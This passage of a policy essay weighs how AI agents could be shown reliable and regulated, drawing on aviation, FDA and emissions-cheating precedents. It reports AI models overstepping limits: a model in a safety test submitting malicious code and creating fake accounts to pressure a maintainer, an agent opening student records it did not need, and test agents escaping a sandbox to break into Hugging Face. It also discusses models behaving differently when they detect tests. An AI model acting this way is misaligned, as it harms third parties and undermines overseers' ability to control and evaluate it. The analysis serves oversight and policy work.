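METR's tasks are also tidier than most office work. If OpenAI's 46 per cent success rate applied to three-hour tasks, the same formula would give 0.26 failures an hour, ten times as many. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) similarly criticises time horizons at 80 per cent success. The horizons estimated from METR's results were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Those estimates were extrapolations, which may explain some of the gap.

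When an agent fails, once every 39 hours, the result is usually a spreadsheet that doesn't add up or a program that doesn't run rather than a disaster, and somebody tries again. The aviation targets limit only the failures that cause serious harm. Dividing the agent's failure rate of 0.026 per hour by each target gives the number of failures of which only one may cause the level of harm that target covers.

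| Target per hour | Failures that may do that much harm |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 1 in 26 million |
| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 1 in 260,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 1 in 2,600 |
| 10⁻³ (minor) | 1 in 26 |

For an agent that pays invoices, a limit of 10⁻⁹ is probably far too strict, and a company might accept 10⁻⁵ for a loss it could survive. For an agent that could kill people, the relevant limit is one catastrophe in 26 million failures. To show that the agent meets it, testers would have to examine about 78 million failures without finding a catastrophe. At one failure every 39 hours, that would take 3 billion hours, the same number that made this kind of testing infeasible for flight software.

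METR's kind of scoring can still miss a catastrophe that an agent causes during a task it completes. For example, an agent that pays the right supplier but also sends that supplier the company's customer list would count as a success.

### The case for learning from mass use

An AI company could reply that a model can reach 3 billion tasks quickly. If people gave one model 100 million comparable tasks a day, it would complete 3 billion in a month. By the rule for failure-free tests, a month without a catastrophe would put the rate of catastrophes below about one in a billion tasks, with 95 per cent confidence. The 22,000 jets that Daniels counted would need about 45 years to fly 3 billion hours.

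This argument is strong. If Downer is right, airliners became safe mainly through service history, and a popular agent accumulates that history faster than any aircraft could. Because the agent's actions are digital, the company can record them, search for near misses and rerun a suspicious task a thousand times, which an airline cannot do with a flight. Real use also includes odd requests that no tester would have thought of. If the model stays stable and the company keeps honest records, agents might one day have better statistical evidence than aircraft do.

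The month of use is itself a risk, though. If the true rate were one catastrophe in ten million tasks, there would be ten catastrophes a day, and the company would find out quickly. Rushby and colleagues' argument for aircraft avoids this risk because the initial fleet is small, whereas a new model may reach millions of users in its first week.

The method also requires someone to notice the failures. If an agent leaks a contract, the leak may go undiscovered for years. Pan and colleagues found that published accounts of AI incidents rarely record how much the system was used, and they decline to calculate failure rates from those accounts.

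### What a new model, a new use or a shared fault does to the count

If a new model arrives every two months and the evidence takes one month to collect, users spend half their time with a model that does not yet have enough evidence to support the reliability claim. The record of earlier models helps somewhat. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for development methods, five models in a row without a catastrophe would leave a one-in-seven chance that the next one causes at least one. That may be too pessimistic for a model that closely resembles the last one, but it is far above one in a billion.

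The 3 billion tasks may also not all be comparable. If only one in 1,000 involves a payment, they include 3 million payments, which can rule out only catastrophe rates above one in a million per payment. If the company then connects the agent to its payroll, none of the earlier tasks are relevant to how it will handle payroll.

Longer tasks can weaken the evidence too, even when each step is familiar. In four experiments with two openly available models, Zhao doubled the number of steps and found that accuracy fell on the steps that the short and long versions shared. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt. An agent that handles single invoices well may therefore do worse when it gets a whole month's invoices at once.

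A shared fault is the most serious problem, as the CrowdStrike outage shows. The Falcon program had contained a mismatch between 21 inputs and 20 for five months when one file reached 8.5 million computers on the same morning and crashed them. If those computers had the faulty version throughout and ran for half of each day, they had logged about 15 billion hours without that crash. From those hours, the rule for failure-free tests would have put the failure rate below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, one-fifth of the limit for a catastrophic aircraft failure.

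The arithmetic was correct but relied on future inputs resembling past ones. Those 15 billion hours amounted to one test repeated, because the twenty-first input always had a wildcard.

Millions of copies of one AI model could share a weakness, and a new kind of web page or a fraudster's email could trigger it in all of them. A second agent that checks the first helps less than it seems to if both run on the same model. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which such agents strongly tended to fail together, so multiplying their failure rates underestimates how often both will fail.

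### Software that recognises a test

All these calculations depend on software behaving the same in a test as in use. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect an official emissions test, then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would only have added to the false evidence. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust while driving on ordinary roads.

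Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that made cars behave differently during emissions tests. A language model could come to behave differently in tests without anybody intending it, because its training data includes text about AI testing and test scenarios often look artificial. A reviewer also couldn't trace this behavior to a specific line of code.

A July 2026 case shows how hard the results are to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

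The institute then replayed the scenario. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement might disappear in real use.

The remarks alone do not prove that, because a model can state that it is in a test and still behave as it would anyway. When the institute told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise, the attack rate did not fall, so a belief that nobody real was involved does not seem to explain the attacks. But if testers cannot tell which explanation is right for the newer models, they cannot use the lower attack rate to estimate what those models will do in a company's inbox.

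## Which parts could be applied to AI agents

A regulator could approve agents for particular uses, require limits on what they can do, make companies report and correct failures, or examine frontier models before release. None of these requires proof that a general-purpose agent is safe for every task, which nobody can yet provide. By December 2026 each approach existed in some form, though often only as a voluntary scheme or a law that had not yet taken effect.

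### Approving one use at a time

The FDA approves a device for a stated use, such as detecting diabetic eye disease. Regulators could treat agents the same way, as Utah's acne pilot already does. A company that wanted an agent to prescribe drugs would have to satisfy whoever regulates prescribing, and would need separate permission for any other dangerous use. Once the use is narrow, engineers can again list the functions, rate the harm from each failure and collect realistic tests.

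In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, the technology writer Ben Lorica (2026) says his default is to use existing laws to govern AI within each industry. He is cautious about new regulation and thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely.

The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt to apply this kind of regulation to AI. It lists "high-risk" uses, which include sorting job applications, scoring people's credit and running safety systems for the electricity supply. A company that offers an AI system for one of these uses must analyse its risks, check its training data, keep technical records and make sure a person can oversee and stop it. For most of the listed uses, the company assesses its own compliance, so the Act is closer to American car regulation than to aircraft certification. AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, is assessed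 as part of that approval.

Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The main difficulty is that an agent does not stay within one use. An ordinary AI office assistant becomes a high-risk system when a manager asks it to rank job applicants. On paper, the Act covers this case, because anyone who puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on the duties of a company that supplies high-risk systems. But the manager may not know this, and even a manager who does has no access to the model's training data.

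A more practical answer would be for the seller to block the listed uses unless the customer has bought a version approved for them. This should stop obvious requests, but it would be less reliable against a manager who in effect asked for a ranking by requesting a summary of 50 CVs and a note of who stood out.

### Putting limits around the agent

Engineers can also leave the agent as it is and restrict what it can do. The hardware interlock that the FDA insisted on for the Therac-25 and runtime monitors on neural networks are similar restrictions. For an agent, the restrictions would be permissions, spending limits and delays that leave time to reverse an action. Conventional software with a fixed function can enforce all of these, so the methods that work for aircraft and railway software also work for the software that restricts the agent.

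The limits have to be outside the model, because a model may not follow its instructions, as happened with Replit's assistant. In autumn 2026, OpenAI held back its newest model after tests raised doubts about whether it followed users' instructions and stayed within its permissions, according to *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

Suppose the company with the invoice agent takes away the agent's access to the bank. The agent can now only send requests to a payment gateway, a small program that accepts a payment if three conditions hold:

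1. The account is on a list of approved suppliers, which the agent cannot edit.
2. The payment is no more than $2,000.
3. The payment would not take the day's total above $10,000.

Anything else goes to a member of staff. The gateway accepts payments on weekdays until 3 p.m. and holds them overnight. At 4 p.m. every Friday an accountant checks the week's payments and can cancel any that are still on hold.

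Now assume the worst, that a fraudster controls the agent completely and has also tricked somebody into adding a false supplier to the list. The agent sends the maximum every day, and the accountant notices on Friday, in time to cancel that day's payments:

4 days × $10,000 = $40,000

This limit does not depend on how often the agent fails or how clever the fraudster is. It also still applies after a change of model, when earlier test results may no longer hold.

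Safety now depends on the gateway, which accepts a payment only if three conditions hold. MC/DC therefore needs only four tests, one in which all three conditions hold and three in which a different one fails each time. But even a program this simple can have a dangerous fault. Suppose the day's total is $8,000 and two payments of $2,000 arrive at the same moment. If the gateway checks both before it records either, each seems to bring the total to exactly $10,000, and the company pays out $12,000. A fraudster who sent 50 requests at once could take far more. Like the Therac-25 error, this fault depends on timing, and none of the four tests would find it. The developer also needs to require the gateway to check and record each payment as a single step.

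Parts of this already exist. Company payment cards have had spending limits for decades. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in 2025, lets a user sign a digital mandate that caps what an agent may spend. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) proposes layered safeguards as one way to keep people in control.

Tight limits can make an agent less useful. If the company pays 400 invoices a month and one in ten is over $2,000, staff have to approve 40, which is manageable. If they had to approve 300, they would probably start approving invoices without reading them, much as people stop trusting an alarm that is usually false. The company can reduce the number of approvals by setting higher limits for suppliers it has paid for years, but this increases the possible loss.

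A more serious problem is that many harms do not pass through a gateway:

- **Leaks:** Once the agent has emailed a confidential contract to a competitor, nobody can reverse that the next morning.
- **Work that people rely on later:** Bad advice, or a program with a hidden fault, may do its damage long after the agent has finished.
- **Many small losses at once:** If the same fraud worked on 100,000 companies with the same limits, each would lose at most $40,000 but together they could lose $4 billion.
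- **Attacks on the limits themselves:** The calculation assumes that the agent cannot edit the supplier list. That becomes harder to guarantee as agents get better at hacking. In September 2026, as Lorica recounts, an internal OpenAI model exploited a mistake in a network's configuration and gained limited access to the internet.

Companies can reduce some of these risks, for example by giving one agent access to the contracts and another access to the email account. But a spending limit doesn't quantify these risks.

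### Reporting and correcting failures

Earlier in 2026 a university hired the auditor Anna August to check an AI agent that answered students' general questions, such as ones about the academic calendar. She found that it had started opening students' personal records, which it did not need. August (2026) writes in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* that the agent did nothing further with the data and that the engineers fixed the problem when they saw it in the access logs. They made no official record because no rule required one.

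In aviation this would count as a near miss, and a pilot or mechanic could report it to NASA in confidence. Other universities with similar agents had no way to learn from this event. August says most organisations she audits keep no records of such events.

European reporting rules would not have helped. August points out that a chatbot for general questions is not a high-risk system, that the duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems does not start until December 2027, and that a near miss without harm would not count as a serious incident.

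The American laws cover different companies. They are aimed at those that develop the most powerful models, not at a university that uses one. Since January 2026 California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 15 days, according to the Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois as the other states that have enacted frontier AI laws with incident reporting. California's definition of an incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, whereas an airline has to report a serious malfunction even if nobody is hurt.

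The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission, and this requirement is already in force. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

August wants every country to require registration of frontier models before deployment, incident reports by a fixed legal deadline, and independent audits that include the environments where companies test unreleased models. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and about 400 other scientists supported an October open letter calling for public disclosure of AI breaches and an international regulator (Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

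A regulator could manage to read a large number of incident reports, though critics might expect it to be overwhelmed. August notes that by late September OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents. At 15 minutes each, reading 20,000 reports would take 5,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work. Investigating them properly would take longer, so a regulator would have to group the reports by likely cause and send investigators to a few, as aviation authorities do with minor incidents. Lorica, who supports reporting of serious incidents, warns that published details could help attackers. NASA's system suggests a compromise in which companies report in confidence and the regulator publishes the lessons once the fault is corrected.

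Reports are of limited use unless somebody can act on them. The AI Act allows the Commission to order a general-purpose model off the market. In the United States, a bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems capable of "catastrophic harm" (Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), Anthropic has offered lawmakers a draft that would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

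A high threshold protects companies from arbitrary shutdowns, a reasonable concern when a model has millions of users. But aviation authorities act before danger is imminent, as they did with the A320 after a single brief upset. An AI company can often comply as quickly as the airlines did by going back to an earlier version of its model, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

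The main weakness of this approach is that it needs failures to learn from, and the first serious one might be a catastrophe. Releasing a model in stages reduces that risk. Gadinis describes how Anthropic judged its most capable model too dangerous for general release in April 2026, gave it to a small group of cybersecurity partners, and widened access in July after the federal government agreed. This resembles the way an airliner's fleet grows slowly, provided the partners use the model in ways similar enough to how everyone else will.

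### Examining frontier models before release

Most of the political argument in 2026 has been about whether outsiders should examine a frontier model before customers can use it. Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that President Trump signed an order on 2 June that lets developers voluntarily give the government a new model for up to 30 days before release. The review focuses on the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the test is classified.

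The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centres that take no money from AI developers. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the administration finished its framework for the evaluations in August without disclosing the contents.

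On 29 September several technology companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that promises independent external audits. *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* (Steinbock, 2026) dismisses the accord as unenforceable. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation had already told the Senate that audits must be mandatory and independent (ARI, 2026).

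Several people want to go further than the June order:

| Proposal | Who would examine the model | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, July | A new standards body, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers | None at first; later a condition of release in the US |
| Geoffrey Hinton, October | A regulator like the FDA | Yes, until the company proves the model safe |
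| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, November | Federal examiners working inside the companies | Not specified |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Yes, but with no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Yes, every advanced model would need a licence |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Yes, under government safety standards |

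Hassabis would allow up to 30 days for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The last three proposals were before Congress in early December, and none had become law.

The November paper, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), names no author or organisation. It proposes that government agencies publish, within six months, a scale of hazard levels with required safeguards for each. American rules use such scales for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model's level would depend on what it could do in three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

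This is a sensible way to adapt assurance levels to a product with no fixed function. Examiners would need to predict only how much damage the worst request could do, not what users will ask for. But it deals with only a few extreme dangers and would not assess whether an agent pays invoices correctly.

### How far the FDA comparison goes

Hinton argues that nobody should be able to invent an AI system and put it straight on sale, since nobody can do that with a drug (Shibu (2026), in *He Helped Create Modern AI*). IT之家 reports that he put the cost of taking a drug through the required process at around a billion dollars and thought AI companies should face requirements at least as demanding.

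Leading AI companies could probably afford that. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes other problems with the comparison. A drug is a fixed substance, but an AI product is hard to define when the model changes often and becomes part of many other products. The possible harms from a frontier model are also deeply uncertain, whereas drug regulators know roughly what kinds of harm to look for. Those harms can spread from one user to people who never chose the product. Different companies may train, adapt and deploy the model, so it is unclear which of them should apply for approval.

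Carpenter and Ezell think governments should learn from other kinds of AI regulation and improve the tests, so that approval might work later. The history of the FDA's software rules supports this view, since the agency did not publish guidance on software evidence until after the Therac-25 accidents.

Testing is an obstacle. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that a proposed federal framework relies on measurements that do not exist. There are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control or a model's ability to improve itself, and the government would develop them with the companies it is supposed to measure. The institute worries that Congress might override state laws before the federal replacement works. The three December bills avoid this problem because none of them overrides stronger state laws.

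If examiners ran 1,000 copies of an agent day and night during a 30-day review, they would log 720,000 hours. If no serious failure occurred, they could use the rule for failure-free tests to exclude serious failure rates above about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. That limit is low enough for the "major" category in aircraft but about 40 times too high for the "hazardous" one. The estimate holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same in both.

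Examiners can be useful without proving a model safe, however, because one clear failure is enough to justify a delay. Gadinis recounts that Britain's AI Security Institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch and found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the model's safeguards in general. That result is convincing even though the institute could never have shown that no other jailbreak existed.

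### Independence, delay and foreign competition

Whoever pays the examiners may influence them. Both Lorica and the Council on Foreign Relations compare an industry-funded AI examiner to the credit-rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, took fees from the companies whose products they rated. The council would have neutral funders pay for writing the standards and let AI companies pay only for shared testing equipment.

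Government examiners are vulnerable to political pressure. Gadinis notes that since a Supreme Court decision in June 2026, the president can control every federal agency except the Federal Reserve, and so could fire an AI regulator for delaying a favoured company. He prefers a private standards board with outside auditors, as in accounting. The international accounting board began in 1973 as a professional club, gained full-time members without company ties in 2001, and now writes standards that more than 140 jurisdictions require.

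This would protect the standard's writers better than the auditors who check compliance with it. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, and Enron's auditor approved its accounts for years before the company collapsed in 2001. Accountants also had centuries of bookkeeping to draw on, while an AI standards board would first have to decide what to measure. It seems more promising to have a board write the standard, the government assign the auditors, and companies pay into a common fund.

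The objection about delay is weaker than it sounds. If a company finishes a model every two months and each one waits a month for review, customers still get a new model every two months, but each arrives a month later. A review takes longer when it finds a fault, but finding faults is its purpose. Urgent corrections would need a faster route, perhaps like the change plans that the FDA accepts in advance for medical devices.

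Foreign competition is a harder objection to answer. A condition of release in the United States would apply to Chinese models too, just as the FAA certifies European aircraft, so American companies need not be at a disadvantage at home. But the condition would not stop a foreign company from moving ahead elsewhere. August argues that registration, reporting and audits do not require anyone to slow down, which is mostly true of her proposals but not of a licence that a regulator can refuse. The Council on Foreign Relations expects allies to resist an American examining body that the industry pays for.

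The legislation could also cause delay. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. A company that releases a new model every two months could release nine in that time.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the isolated environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Law360 describes the attack as inadvertent and autonomous. According to August, OpenAI staff noticed warning signs weeks before outsiders learned of the problem.

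| Approach | What it might have done | Why it might have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for each use | Very little | Nobody had put the agents to a regulated use |
| Limits around the agent | Kept them off the internet | They had already escaped one set of limits |
| Reporting and correction | Turned weeks of warning signs into an order to stop the tests | The law would have to cover near misses in testing |
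| Examination before release | Found the same behaviour in a safer setting | The break-in happened during testing, before any release |

Better limits are the measure most likely to have prevented the break-in. OpenAI later described cutting off live internet access during training, adding several layers of isolation and using its strongest models to attack those defences. A test environment without a working internet connection would have stopped these agents, whatever they were trying to do. But OpenAI had believed its original sandbox was adequate, so someone outside the company should probably check the new one.

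California's law would probably not have required a report of the warning signs, because nobody was hurt. August's proposals would come closer to requiring one, since her audits would cover test environments, but the reporting deadline would have to start with the first warning, not the break-in.

A review before release would have come too late. Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act addresses this problem most directly, because it would have government evaluators test models before a company used them internally. The evaluators would still need a working sandbox.

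The order would be different for other accidents. If an agent prescribed the wrong drug, approval for that particular use would matter most, since isolating the agent from the internet would not help the patient. At August's university, a simple permission setting that kept the agent out of students' records would have been enough.
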